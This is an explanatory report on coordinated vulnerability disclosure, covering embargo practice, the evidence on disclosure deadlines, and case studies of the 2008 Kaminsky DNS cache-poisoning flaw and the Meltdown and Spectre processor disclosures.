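# Coordinated vulnerability disclosure and its limits for harms that cannot be patched

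## How coordinated disclosure works and what it assumes

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a security flaw in a product tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair, and publishes the details when the repair is out or a deadline passes. Older texts call this "responsible disclosure". The main alternative is full disclosure, in which the finder publishes everything without giving the maker advance notice. Coordinated disclosure developed around software, where a maker can usually write a repair and send it to customers over the internet. Most of the software industry now treats it as the normal way to handle a flaw.

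The finder is the person who discovers the flaw, and the vendor is whoever can change the product, whether a large company or a few volunteers. Sometimes a third party, the coordinator, connects them. The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this work since 1988. Its *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) defines the practice as gathering information from finders, coordinating how stakeholders share it, and disclosing flaws and their mitigations to the public. Unlike a patch, which removes a flaw, a mitigation only makes it harder or more expensive to exploit.

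### One flaw from discovery to installation

This hypothetical example follows the usual steps of coordinated disclosure. A researcher is testing an open source library that reads image files. Volunteers maintain the library, and phones, browsers and printers from dozens of companies contain copies of it. She finds that a malformed image makes the library write data into the wrong part of memory, and that an attacker could send a carefully made image to run commands on the recipient's device.

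Someone who finds a vulnerability must first decide whether to tell the maintainers. In *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, CERT/CC says it knows of no requirement for finders to report to vendors. A buyer may also pay her for an exploit, a working method or program that uses the flaw to do harm. If she reports the flaw, it may get fixed, and she may receive public credit and sometimes a reward, known as a bug bounty. She also risks a long correspondence, a vendor that never answers, or a threat of litigation. CERT/CC has seen inexperienced vendors treat even a polite question about a bounty as a demand for payment.

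The researcher who found the fault writes to the project's security address and lists the steps that reproduce it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, advises maintainers in its *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* to acknowledge such a message within a day or two, before they have assessed it. The private report gives the maintainers a head start over attackers, which full disclosure would not, but it also puts them under time pressure they did not choose. CERT/CC treats maintainers as non-responsive if they have not replied for at least two weeks and an agreed publication date has passed. If nobody set a date, it does so six weeks after their last reply. The researcher may then publish, ideally sending the maintainers a copy a few days beforehand, or ask a coordinator to take over.

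The maintainers then reproduce the fault and check whether it compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data. If it does not, they close the report and ask the reporter to refile it as an ordinary bug. If it does but they decline to act, CERT/CC considers her implied obligation to them over. They rate the severity of a confirmed flaw, usually on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10 and counts 9 and above as critical. They use the rating to decide how much other work to put aside. A vendor that rates a flaw too low saves itself work but puts its users at risk.

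The two sides then agree on the length of the embargo, the period in which everyone who knows of the flaw keeps it secret. OpenSSF cites a maximum of 14 days on the private mailing list that Linux distributors share, 45 days at CERT/CC and 90 at Google. A longer embargo gives the maintainers more time to get the repair right, but an attacker may find the same flaw in the meantime, while users who don't know about it can't take precautions. CERT/CC therefore tells vendors to reconsider the embargo when a second finder reports the same flaw, since it is evidently not hard to find, and to end the embargo immediately if anyone is already using the flaw in attacks.

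The maintainers write the repair in private, because an attacker who follows the project's public code could recognise a security fix before users can install it. Fewer people therefore review the change, and OpenSSF concedes that it may fail to fix the problem or may break something else. *Talos* (2017) divides the work into triage, construction of the patch and regression testing (checking that the change has not damaged anything that worked). For eight vulnerabilities whose patches took more than a day to create, construction took 89% of the time. One flaw in ProFTPD, a file server program, went through five attempted patches, the last of them 96 days after the first. If the embargo is about to end and no complete repair exists, OpenSSF prefers a partial patch that makes the attack much harder, with a plain warning that it is partial. If there is no patch, it advises publishing anyway,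 with whatever workarounds exist.

Other companies' products also include our hypothetical library, so the maintainers have to decide whom else to tell before publication. OpenSSF suggests giving between 1 and 30 working days' notice. This lets a phone maker, for example, test the patch on its own devices and ship it the day the flaw becomes public, instead of learning of the flaw at the same time as attackers. But any recipient may leak the information. CERT/CC warns that the chance of a failed embargo "grows dramatically" with the number of parties, and recommends shorter embargoes for larger groups. The processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre later made this problem acute. The maintainers also may not know every company that uses their library, such as one that put it in a printer, and those they don't know will learn of the flaw only when it is published.

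Meanwhile, the maintainers request a CVE identifier, the public catalogue number for a known vulnerability, from an organisation authorised to assign one. The identifier is free, and it matters because many companies watch the catalogue but not the announcements of individual projects.

On release day the project publishes the new version with an advisory that names the affected versions and credits the finder, who usually publishes her own account. OpenSSF recommends releasing on a Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday away from holidays, so that administrators are at work. Attackers can usually work out the attack by comparing the old and new versions, so OpenSSF thinks that withholding details helps for a few days at most. If the code is open source, attackers may be able to see the patch before release day. Schoen (2022), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, examined 75 flaws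 in browsers with public source code. On average, the patch appeared in the public code 37 days before a browser containing it was released. For WebKit, the engine in Apple's browser, the average was 61 days.

This still leaves the patch gap, the time between the release of a fix and its installation by the people at risk. Willis (2020), also of Project Zero, points out that users become safer only once they know about a bug and, typically, patch their devices, not when someone finds it or the vendor fixes it. In the invented case, browsers would update themselves within days, but many of the printers probably never would. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026) describes a "last-mile" problem across critical flaws, in which repair has not kept up with faster publication.

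### The dispute over publication

Little of this was settled in the 1990s. Finders complained that vendors ignored private reports, or sat on them for years, because a flaw did the vendor no harm while the public was unaware of it. Some finders began posting full details to open mailing lists, most prominently Bugtraq, founded in 1993. Vendors replied that such posts helped criminals. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, made this case in his 2001 essay *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, after a year in which several destructive worms had exploited flaws that were already public. He objected to the publication of step-by-step instructions for attack, but did not ask finders to keep quiet about flaws.

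By then CERT/CC had chosen a middle course. From 2000 its policy was to publish 45 days after a report, with some exceptions, whether or not a patch existed. Deadlines became firmer over the next decade and a half. *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (Evans, Grosse and colleagues, 2010), from Google's security team, argued that vendors were using "responsible" disclosure to delay repairs indefinitely, and proposed 60 days as a reasonable upper limit for critical flaws in widely deployed software. It also objected to the name, which implied that a finder who lost patience was behaving irresponsibly. Project Zero, which Google founded in 2014, adopted a 90-day deadline and enforced it against everyone, including Google.

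In the same years, the International Organization for Standardization issued two formal standards, ISO/IEC 30111 in 2013 and ISO/IEC 29147 in 2014, and it has since revised both. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a vendor receives reports from outsiders and publishes advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the vendor's internal work, from investigating a report to releasing the remedy.

The word "coordinated" still causes confusion. Project Zero's policy FAQ (2019) uses it for an arrangement in which the vendor alone decides when the finder may publish. Project Zero's researchers had worked that way for over a decade, but gave it up after finding that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Most current usage is broader and includes private reports with a deadline. This report uses the broader sense.

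Evans and colleagues described the argument for full disclosure as follows. Attackers may already be using a flaw when a finder discovers it, so users need to know immediately so they can switch off the affected feature or restrict access to it. Publicity also makes vendors work faster. The argument for coordination is that publishing before a patch exists exposes people who could have stayed safe if the finder had waited. Evans and colleagues wrote that there was no particular consensus on which policy keeps users safer.

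Another camp would publish very little about a flaw at any time. *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2004) describes a debate between supporters of full and instant disclosure and supporters of "limited or no disclosure". The latter hold that a description of a flaw helps attackers, who can act on it at once, more than ordinary users, who cannot. The vendor can include the repair in a routine update without announcing it. The security researcher Eric Rescorla made a careful case for this position in 2004, when he asked whether finding security holes was a good idea at all. He argued that if a product contains many flaws, and two people searching it seldom find the same one, then removing one flaw barely reduces the number available to attackers, while announcing it endangers everyone who is slow to install the patch.

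The usual reply is that flaws do not stay secret. Project Zero reports that attackers study patches and quickly work out the full details, even when the vendor and the finder try to withhold them. Attackers also find the same flaws independently, often enough that Project Zero built its policy around it. This reasoning seems right for flaws that someone will patch. If no patch will ever exist, attackers have none to study, and the case for secrecy depends on how soon someone else finds the flaw and whether users could act on a warning.

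Project Zero's defence of publishing unpatched flaws has a similar limit. Its researchers argue that publishing a flaw after a missed deadline does little to help attackers in the short run, because a typical report covers only one flaw in a chain, turning it into a working attack takes considerable skill, and the patch usually follows soon after. They also say that attackers prefer published design and logic flaws that need little further work. Their argument is therefore weakest for the flaws that are easiest to exploit, and it assumes that a patch will eventually arrive.

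### Whether deadlines speed repair

Supporters of deadlines claim that publicity, or the prospect of it, makes vendors release patches sooner. Ashish Arora and colleagues tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). Using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, they estimated the chance that a vendor that had not yet released a patch would do so at a given moment, before and after the flaw became public. Disclosure multiplied that chance by nearly two and a half. If the chance were otherwise constant, the expected remaining wait for a patch would fall to about two fifths of what it had been.

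That is a large effect, but the flaws that became public early were not chosen at random, a limitation of any study of this design. A flaw may come out early because attackers are already using it, in which case the vendor would have hurried anyway. The study also measures what vendors do after publication, while a deadline is supposed to work through the threat of publication.

Project Zero's record is the best evidence on how vendors respond to the threat of publication. In February 2015, Google reported that vendors had fixed 154 of the team's bugs, 85% of them within 90 days (Google, 2015). Among the 73 of those bugs filed since the previous October, the share was 95%. Five years later, Willis reported the most often quoted figure, that vendors were fixing 97.7% of reports within the deadline policy. Around 2014, some repairs had taken six months or more.

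Fixes counted as "within the deadline" can include those made during a grace period, which vendors have been able to request since February 2015 if they expect to finish within 14 days after the deadline. Project Zero's count from then to July 2025 covers 1,927 vulnerabilities. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period, and the team published the remaining 60 with no patch available. Project Zero's 96.9% "under deadline" figure therefore includes fixes made in the grace period, and the 97.7% figure from 2020 probably does too. The share fixed within 90 days is 84.5%, almost exactly what Google reported at the start of 2015. Vendors have learned to finish by day 104, but it is less clear that many more of them now finish by day 90.

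Average repair times did fall, by Schoen's figures, from 67 days for bugs reported in 2019 to 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021. But the deadline was 90 days throughout, so its introduction cannot explain a fall that came five years later. In 2020, Project Zero began a trial that rewarded early fixes with more time for users to install them. Willis (2021) found no significant shift in how long vendors took to develop patches during the trial, but Schoen's later figures show the largest fall between 2019 and 2020. Either finding may be due to chance, since the sample had 87 bugs in 2020 and the mix of targets was changing. Schoen warns that differences in the numbers may not be statistically significant.

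The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from finders and passes them to vendors, allows 120 days. In a sample of 1,417 of its advisories, *SoK* (2026) found a median time to release of between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026, although the median for the latest, incomplete quarter was 148 days, based on only 28 cases. Vendors took about 100 days when given 120 and about 60 when given 90, so they appear to work to the deadline they have. However, the two programmes report flaws in different products, and the 100-day figure is a median while the 60-day figure is an average.

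Repairs are much slower outside such programmes. *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (2018) examined reports of cross-site scripting, a common type of website flaw, made through a bug bounty platform, and found that repairs took more than seven months on average. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites a study of 1,396 reports about Python packages, in which developers dealt with 41% of the flaws only after publication, with a median delay of two months. Deadlines don't explain the whole difference, because many small sites and projects have no security staff, while Microsoft, Apple and Google, which received most of Project Zero's reports, have large security teams.

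Schoen also cautions that reports from his team, Project Zero, may be outliers, because vendors trust the team's work and know it will publish. Project Zero understands that some vendors move its reports ahead of those without deadlines. If so, part of the measured gain comes from vendors reordering their queues, and finders who set no deadline wait longer. This is hard to check because vendors and coordinators seldom publish the necessary dates. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) relays this complaint from earlier work on measuring response times.

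Patches released quickly can also be poor. Willis wrote in 2020 that vendors too often "papered over the cracks", and worried that pressure for fast patches might make this worse. A count of patches released on time includes the bad ones, and it doesn't measure installation, which happens after release.

The most important gap in the evidence for deadlines is the choice of cases. Project Zero's lifetime percentages cover only reports that it lists as new or fixed. They leave out those that vendors marked as ones they will not fix, which made up 14 of the 376 reports from 2019 to 2021. This hardly matters for ordinary software, but it means that the evidence comes almost entirely from flaws that a vendor could repair and agreed to repair. A finder cannot use it to decide what to do about a flaw that has no repair.

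### Four conditions

Keeping a flaw secret for 90 days leaves users unaware of a danger they are already in. People who practice coordinated disclosure accept this because they expect the wait to lead to a better outcome. The following four conditions are this reference's own summary of what has to be true for that expectation to be reasonable. Each can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

1. **Someone can change the flawed thing.** The private report needs a recipient who is able to act on it. The image library had maintainers; an abandoned product has none, and a device that cannot accept updates may have a willing maker and still be beyond repair.

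2. **The change removes the harm at bearable cost.** OpenSSF asks maintainers not to take away functions that users rely on unless a repair truly requires it. If the only cure is to switch the product off, or if every available change leaves part of the danger in place, the end of the embargo brings users a choice between losses.

3. **The secret holds until the change is ready.** Everyone who knows must keep quiet, and nobody else may find the flaw in the meantime. Long repairs and long lists of recipients both work against this, and the flaws that are hardest to repair tend to need both.

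4. **The change reaches those at risk before attackers can use the announcement.** A patch tells attackers where to look. Since 2021 Project Zero has held back technical details for 30 days after a timely fix so that users can install it, which helps the owner of a browser that updates itself and does nothing for the owner of the printer.

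## The 2008 DNS flaw: a secret repair across many vendors

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use to reach each other. Almost every web page, email and software update begins with such a lookup. In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to insert false addresses into the system within seconds. The weakness was in the design of DNS, so most DNS software had it and no single company could repair it. The software makers privately agreed on a change and released it together.

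### How a forged reply gets in

A user's computer normally sends its query to a resolver, a server that usually belongs to the user's internet provider. If the resolver doesn't have the address, it queries a root server, which refers it to the servers for .com, which refer it to the servers for example.com. The resolver then stores their answer in its cache for a set period, the "time to live", which can range from seconds to days. Until that period ends, everyone who uses the resolver gets the stored answer.

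An attacker who places a false answer in the cache can therefore redirect all of those users at once, even though they typed the right name. Engineers call this cache poisoning. In *Black Ops 2008*, the slides for his conference talk, Kaminsky (2008) described how attackers could intercept email, collect the password-reset links that websites send out, and replace software updates with malware. Encrypted web connections offered less protection than they should have, because many of the companies that certify a website's identity checked applicants by sending an email or visiting a web page, and both checks relied on DNS.

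Most DNS messages travel as single packets without a signature, and a sender can put a false return address on a packet. *Measures for Making DNS More Resilient against Forged Answers* (Hubert and van Mook, 2009) lists what a resolver checks before it accepts a reply. The reply must repeat the question, come from the server the resolver asked, arrive at the port the question was sent from, and carry the same 16-bit identification number as the question. A port is a number that tells a computer which program a packet is for. An attacker who had prompted the question already knew its wording. The server was usually one of two or three, and most resolvers used the same port for every question, so the attacker mainly had to guess the identification number, which has 65,536 possible values.

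### Unlimited attempts

The resolver accepts the first reply that matches, so the attacker races the real server. He has a head start because he triggers the question himself and can send forgeries while it is still on its way. In Kaminsky's example, 100 forged replies arrive before the real one. If each carries a different number, the attacker wins about one race in 655.

If the attacker loses the race, the resolver stores the true answer and doesn't ask again until the answer's time to live expires. At one race a day, 655 races take nearly two years. Engineers had come to treat this delay as a protection, although nobody had designed it as one.

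Kaminsky found a way to avoid the wait. The time to live applies to each name separately, so the attacker requests 1.example.com, then 2.example.com, and so on. These names don't exist and no cache holds them, so each request starts a new race. Winning a race for 83.example.com would be useless in itself because nobody visits it. The forged reply therefore refers the resolver to www.example.com and supplies a false address for that server. Resolvers accepted and cached the false address because a server for example.com may legitimately give information about other names in the same domain.

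Hubert and van Mook calculate that an attacker who sends 7,000 forged packets (about 4.5 megabits) a second has an even chance of success within seven seconds. Keeping outsiders away from a resolver didn't prevent the attack, because an image on a web page or a bounced email could make a resolver behind a firewall look up any name the attacker chose.

### What port randomisation added

The vendors' repair made resolvers pick an unpredictable port for each question, so that an attacker had to guess the port and the identification number together. About 64,000 ports are available at most. With 100 forged replies per race, the average number of races needed is:

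- with a fixed port, 65,536 ÷ 100, or about 655;
- with a random port, 65,536 × 64,000 ÷ 100, or about 42 million.

The second figure is an upper limit because real products used fewer ports. Kaminsky put the odds against a single forged reply succeeding after the repair at between 164 million and 2.1 billion to one. Those odds correspond to about 2,500 to 33,000 ports and 1.6 million to 21 million races.

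The attack still works in principle. At the same 7,000 packets a second, Hubert and van Mook's seven seconds become about 116 hours, or just under five days, and a faster connection shortens the wait in proportion. By 10 August 2008, the engineers who maintain the DNS standards had a report of a successful laboratory attack, which Vixie (2008) discussed in the message *first succesful (lab) spoof of a fully source port randomized server reported*. A programmer in Moscow had completed the attack in under ten hours, using two powerful computers and a fast connection.

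The repair was therefore a mitigation, and its makers presented it as one. The official notice, CERT/CC's *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008), warned that port randomisation could not completely prevent poisoning without changes to the protocol. Port randomisation did make attacks easier to notice. On release day, Weimer (2008), in *DNS vulnerability CVE-2008-1447/VU#800113*, told other security teams that an attacker would now have to send billions of packets, whereas on an unrepaired resolver the only sign of an attack would be the wrong data in the cache.

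### Fourteen weeks of secrecy

According to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008), Kaminsky found the flaw while trying to deliver video faster by getting around the time to live, and later realised what else the trick could do. He called Paul Vixie, president of the Internet Systems Consortium (ISC), the nonprofit that maintains BIND, the most widely used DNS server software. Kaminsky explained the flaw in about 20 seconds, and Vixie asked him never to repeat it over an unsecured mobile phone.

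They arranged a meeting at Microsoft's campus in Redmond on 31 March. Representatives of 16 vendors attended, according to *The man who changed Internet security* (Vamosi, 2008). Some attendees flew in without knowing what the flaw was. The group needed a change that would work for every domain without requiring its owner to do anything.

Kaminsky's slides describe a proposal for a narrower repair, which would change a single character of code so that a resolver kept a stored name server address for its full time to live. With that change, if Google moved its name servers, resolvers might keep using the old ones for 95 hours. Kaminsky thought no operator would install a patch that risked such an outage. The attack also had about 15 variants, and port randomisation made all of them harder.

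Port randomisation also had the advantage of revealing little about the flaw. The programmer Daniel Bernstein had already built it into his own DNS software, and the weakness it addressed had long been known. In an exchange preserved by Gont (2008) in *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning*, Steven Bellovin recalled that Vixie had described the danger of guessable numbers in 1995, under the heading "What We Cannot Fix". Someone comparing the old and new software would see a sensible general precaution that did not reveal the attack's use of non-existent names. Securosis (2008), a security firm that helped with the announcement, told readers that nobody could directly work out the flaw from the fix.

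CERT/CC, which had learned of the flaw on 19 March, then had to find everyone else who made DNS software. *Responsible Disclosure* (Faber, 2008), a case study by a CERT/CC staff member, explains that it first sent out a survey with no technical details to learn which companies had written their own DNS software. It sent the details and the timetable only in a second round. It contacted roughly 150 vendors. The formal notices went to Hewlett-Packard on 21 April, Apple on 5 May and the Linux distribution Gentoo on 6 June. Despite the number of recipients, nothing reached the public before the patches came out on 8 July, fourteen weeks after the meeting.

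### The leak, thirteen days after release

On release day Kaminsky said the flaw was serious but did not describe it, and he asked other researchers not to speculate about it in public for 30 days. The request was in effect a second embargo, covering people who had never agreed to the first. He planned to explain the flaw in full on 6 August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas.

Many of them resented it. Administrators had to decide whether to alter a service their whole organisation depended on, without being able to judge the danger, and the patch didn't work properly with some corporate firewalls. Several researchers suspected a publicity stunt. Thomas Ptacek of Matasano Security wrote that he doubted there was much to the announcement. Kaminsky briefed him and another sceptic privately, and both changed their minds. Vamosi reports that Kaminsky came to think he should have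 told more people beforehand.

The flaw also proved easier to work out than Securosis had suggested. According to Kaminsky's slides, the first person to rediscover it needed about two days. For a while, people who worked it out kept quiet. On 21 July the German researcher Halvar Flake published a guess. In *DNS Speculation*, Flake (2008) approved of the private work with vendors but did not believe a ban on discussion gained anyone time, and thought it misled the public. He had read a few basic texts, including the German Wikipedia article on DNS, and said his guess was probably wrong.

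Flake's guess about the flaw was close enough. The same day, a full explanation that Matasano had prepared for August appeared on the company's blog. Dagon (2008), in *DNS issue accidentally leaked?*, at first suspected self-promotion but concluded that someone had posted it by mistake. Matasano soon took the post down, but others had already copied it. One surviving copy, *Reliable DNS Forgery in 2008* (ecopeland, 2008), opens by confirming that Flake had found the flaw.

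Working attack code appeared two days later in Metasploit, a public toolkit for security testing. By 30 July investigators had confirmed the first attacks. One poisoned an AT&T server and sent its users to a fake Google page filled with the attacker's advertisements. The victims included the author of the first published exploit, according to the timeline kept by DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators and researchers.

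In Austria, the best-measured country, more than two thirds of resolvers were still unpatched when the flaw leaked on 21 July. Lendl and Kaplan (2008), in *Patching Nameservers*, used the logs of a name server for Austria's .at domain, which recorded the port each query came from and so showed which resolvers had switched to random ports. About 15% already used random ports before the announcement, and roughly a quarter did by 21 July. Because some of the largest internet providers had patched early, unpatched resolvers accounted for a smaller share of traffic, but they still sent about half of all queries.

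Other measurements gave different levels, partly because they covered different groups. Kaminsky's website let visitors test their own resolver. eWeek's *Researcher Urges Prompt Patch to Fix DNS Flaw* put the share found vulnerable at 86% in the first days, and VentureBeat reported that it was still over half in late July. These visitors had presumably heard the warning, so they aren't a fair sample. Faber's network data showed 62% of servers vulnerable at the start and 25% after a month.

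Faber's data are also relevant to Flake's argument. Among home users, the vulnerable share fell from 70% to 47% after the first weekend but barely changed in the second week, so the extra days of silence did little for them. Among servers, it fell by about ten percentage points in the first week and then by a steady eight points a week. Each week without an exploit therefore left fewer servers exposed, which supports Kaminsky's request. It is unclear from these figures whether administrators would have acted faster if he had told them what the flaw was.

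### SAD DNS and signed replies

Port randomisation works only if the attacker has to guess the port and the identification number together. In 2020 Keyu Man, Zhiyun Qian and colleagues at the University of California, Riverside, and Tsinghua University found a way to discover the port first. *DNS Cache Poisoning Attack Reloaded* describes their attack, which they called SAD DNS.

It used a side channel, which is information that a system reveals indirectly while doing something else. A computer that receives a packet on a closed port normally returns an error message. Linux limited how many of these errors it sent in a given time, and a single limit covered all recipients. The attacker sends probes to a batch of ports, forged to look as if they came from the real name server, and then sends one probe to a closed port from his own address. If every port in the batch was closed, the resulting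 errors have used up the limit and he receives no error. If the resolver was waiting for its answer on one of those ports, that port was open and produced no error, so the limit has not been reached and he receives one. He then narrows the batch down to the single open port.

After that he only needs to guess the identification number. The two searches cover about 130,000 possibilities (64,000 + 65,536) instead of 4.2 billion (64,000 × 65,536). He also has to delay the genuine reply long enough to finish, for instance by flooding the real server. Man and colleagues estimated that about a third of open resolvers, which answer questions from anyone, were vulnerable. Linux developers closed this side channel by making the error limit unpredictable, but resolvers still depend on keeping the port secret.

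The structural fix is DNSSEC, a set of extensions that lets the owner of a domain cryptographically sign its records. A resolver checks the signature with the domain's public key, which it verifies through signed records at each level above, up to the root. The resolver then rejects a forged reply even if the attacker has guessed every number. ISC's *CVE-2008-1447* (2025) still describes DNSSEC as the only full solution to Kaminsky's flaw.

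DNSSEC existed in 2008, but Vixie explained in CircleID's *Not a Guessing Game* that nobody could get the root or .com signed soon enough. Operators signed the root in 2010 and .com in 2011. By the mid-2020s, still only around one in twenty .com domains had signatures, and around a third of internet users had a resolver that checked them. DNSSEC protects a user only when the domain is signed and the user's resolver checks the signature. If a domain owner lets a signature expire or mishandles a key, the domain becomes unreachable for everyone whose resolver checks. Most websites have also adopted encryption, which limits what an attacker can do with a false address and makes signing seem less urgent.

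### How far the four conditions held

Nobody owned DNS, but a small number of suppliers made the software on most resolvers and could change it, and Kaminsky knew whom to call. MIT Technology Review asked what would have happened if the person who found the flaw had lacked Kaminsky's connections, since no organisation was responsible for repairing flaws in the internet's basic protocols.

The change was manageable because it did less than DNSSEC would have done. Most operators needed only a software update. It gave little protection to some networks whose routers rewrote the port numbers and made them predictable again. Faber found that this problem affected 5 to 10% of machines.

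The flaw stayed secret until the patches were ready, and Faber judged that the long wait had added minimal risk. He worked for the organisation that coordinated the disclosure, so he was partly assessing his own colleagues' work. Earlier attacks could also have gone unnoticed, because poisoning an unpatched resolver left few traces, although no evidence of any has emerged.

The patches did not reach everyone in time. In Faber's data, a quarter of the servers were still vulnerable after a month, so keeping to the planned 30 days would have reduced the damage without preventing it. Faber thought 30 days would have been sufficient because most of the patching was over by then. According to *One in ten DNS servers still vulnerable to poisoning*, a November study commissioned by the DNS equipment vendor Infoblox found more than 10% of servers, about 1.3 million, still unpatched.

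Kaminsky told his audience that they had been lucky with this bug and that the next one would not go so smoothly. They were lucky partly because an existing technique could make the attack far harder without pointing directly to how it worked. If the patch had revealed the trick with non-existent names, attackers could have started work on 8 July, when hardly anyone had installed the fix.

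## Meltdown and Spectre: who was told during the embargo

Meltdown let an ordinary program on most Intel processors read the operating system's protected memory, which can hold passwords and encryption keys. Spectre affected Intel, AMD and Arm processors. It let an attacker make other programs leak their data, so one customer on a shared cloud computer might read another's data.

Like the DNS flaw, Meltdown and Spectre came from a design that competing suppliers shared, and no company could deal with them alone. CERT/CC had contacted about 150 vendors about the DNS flaw in 2008, but in 2017 a small group of large companies ran the disclosure without an outside coordinator and kept the flaws secret for seven months. Many of the people responsible for protecting computers learned of them at the same time as the attackers, when the news came out.

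### From the first report to publication

According to the Daily Herald's *Inside the semiconductor industry's meltdown*, the malware researcher Anders Fogh spent part of 2016 trying to interest a group at Graz University of Technology in attacks like Meltdown and Spectre. The Graz researchers thought Intel would have caught such an obvious mistake in testing, and they spent little time on the idea. Jann Horn, a 22-year-old member of Google's Project Zero, found both flaws on his own in April 2017. He reported them to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June (Horn, 2018).

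Project Zero's usual 90-day period would have ended on 30 August. In a letter to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Intel (2018) wrote that Project Zero consulted the companies working on mitigations and eventually extended the deadline to 9 January 2018. This lengthened the period to 222 days. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* reports that the seven companies that answered the committee's questions attributed the extension to the complexity of the flaws and their fixes.

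Part of the repair had to be done in public, because anyone can read proposed changes to Linux. By the middle of 2017 the Graz group had written KAISER, a change that separates the memory of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) more strictly from that of ordinary programs. They meant it for a lesser weakness and did not know that it also blocked Meltdown. In the autumn they noticed programmers from Google, Amazon and Microsoft working hard on KAISER, sometimes without giving a reason. Daniel Gruss, a member of the group, recalled that Amazon had measured a slowdown of about 400% in certain operations and still wanted every Linux user to take the patch, which made no sense for the weakness KAISER was supposed to address.

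Others were getting close by then. Fogh had published an unsuccessful attempt at the attack on 28 July. Thomas Prescher, of the German firm Cyberus Technology, got it to work in late November, and the Graz researchers did so on 3 December. Both teams told Intel at about the same time and heard nothing for more than a week. On 13 December Intel replied that it already had reports of the flaws. It was reluctant to involve the teams until they pressed.

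CERT/CC advises reconsidering an embargo when a second finder turns up, but the companies kept the January date after two more teams reported the flaws. The new discoveries were only partly independent, since Prescher started from Fogh's post and the work on KAISER had made the Graz group suspicious, but an attacker could have followed the same clues.

In late December AMD came close to naming the mechanism when it submitted a Linux patch with a note explaining that its own processors did not allow "speculative references" to protected data. A reader quoted the note a few days later in *Intel hardware bug* (Tancsa, 2018), a thread on a FreeBSD mailing list. Willison (2018) relays one observer's remark that the Linux changes looked like a security patch being rushed to meet a deadline.

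The technology site The Register reported an Intel flaw on 2 January, and by the next day someone had posted code that they claimed demonstrated it. The companies abandoned their planned disclosure date of 9 January and published on 3 January, after what the Daily Herald describes as a day and a night of frantic activity to agree on what to say. They failed to agree, and shortly before Intel held a call to present the problem as industry-wide, AMD announced that its products were at little or no risk.

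As far as anyone can tell from the public record, the secret came out mainly through the fix, not because a recipient talked. Kaminsky's group had used a fix that looked like a sensible general precaution. But KAISER slowed computers down and its supporters were obviously in a hurry, so an attentive reader could tell that it was meant for something serious.

### Who knew before 3 January

Intel told Microsoft soon after it heard from Horn. Arm, which licenses processor designs to other manufacturers, told some of its customers within ten days, according to Senate testimony in July 2018 by its chief marketing officer, Joyce Kim (Nextgov, *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures*). Intel says it worked in two stages. A core group developed the mitigations, and once these were far enough along, Intel gave computer manufacturers and cloud companies what they needed to install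 them, on condition that they kept it confidential until 9 January.

FreeBSD, a free operating system that runs many servers and network devices, was told near the end of the embargo. Its security officer, Tetlow (2018), wrote in *Response to Meltdown and Spectre* that his team heard in late December, had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and finished its fixes later because of the short notice. On 8 January the team was still writing its Meltdown fix and expected testing to run into the following week. The project got its briefing through the FreeBSD Foundation (2018), which already had a working relationship with Intel. On 3 January, a day after The Register published its story, a FreeBSD developer told users not to expect an official statement before the embargo ended.

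Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the three largest cloud companies, had known about the flaws for months, while smaller ones found out from the news. Data Center Dynamics' *Cloud companies come together to tackle Meltdown and Spectre* describes how the French host Scaleway contacted two competitors, Packet and OVH, and the group then grew around a shared Slack channel. Linode (2018), another member, told its customers that the hardware manufacturers had provided incomplete information. It first discussed the flaws in detail with the manufacturers only after publication. More than 25 second-tier providers eventually pooled what they knew, according to an Ars Technica report relayed by Digital Journal. Amazon joined them within about a week, as did core members of the teams behind the Linux distributions Red Hat and Ubuntu.

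CERT/CC and US-CERT, the federal government's computer emergency team, also learned of the flaws on 3 January. None of the seven companies that wrote to the House committee had told either of them.

### Whether a larger group would have leaked

The companies defended telling so few people. Intel argued that it had informed only those who could help, and that telling more people would have raised the risk of a leak without producing mitigations any sooner. It gave a separate reason for leaving out the operators of power stations and hospitals. Attackers have to run their own code on a machine to exploit the flaws, and Intel reasoned that industrial control systems seldom run outside software.

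The first part of this argument fails for FreeBSD, which had to write its own repair and finished later because it started later. It holds up better for the smaller cloud firms, which couldn't have repaired a processor or written much of the Linux patch. But before they could protect anyone, they still had to find out which of their machines were vulnerable, test the patches, plan the restarts and decide what to tell customers. In a letter quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018), two committee chairmen, John Thune and Greg Walden, wrote that late notice to companies that must test patches extensively can significantly increase the risk.

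Intel's reasoning seems sound for control systems, but it is also an argument against how the cloud firms were treated. Manion (2018), in *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, told the Senate that the danger was greatest where several users run code on one machine. His example was shared hosting, the business that Packet, Linode and Scaleway were in.

Manion, who led vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, called the process "reasonably successful" because competitors had cooperated and the big providers had protected many users at once. But he thought the companies had put too much weight on preventing a leak. CERT/CC itself tells more vendors and accepts a higher risk of leaks. He said that in 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, he knew of a few leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had notified, and none by US-CERT or its sister teams.

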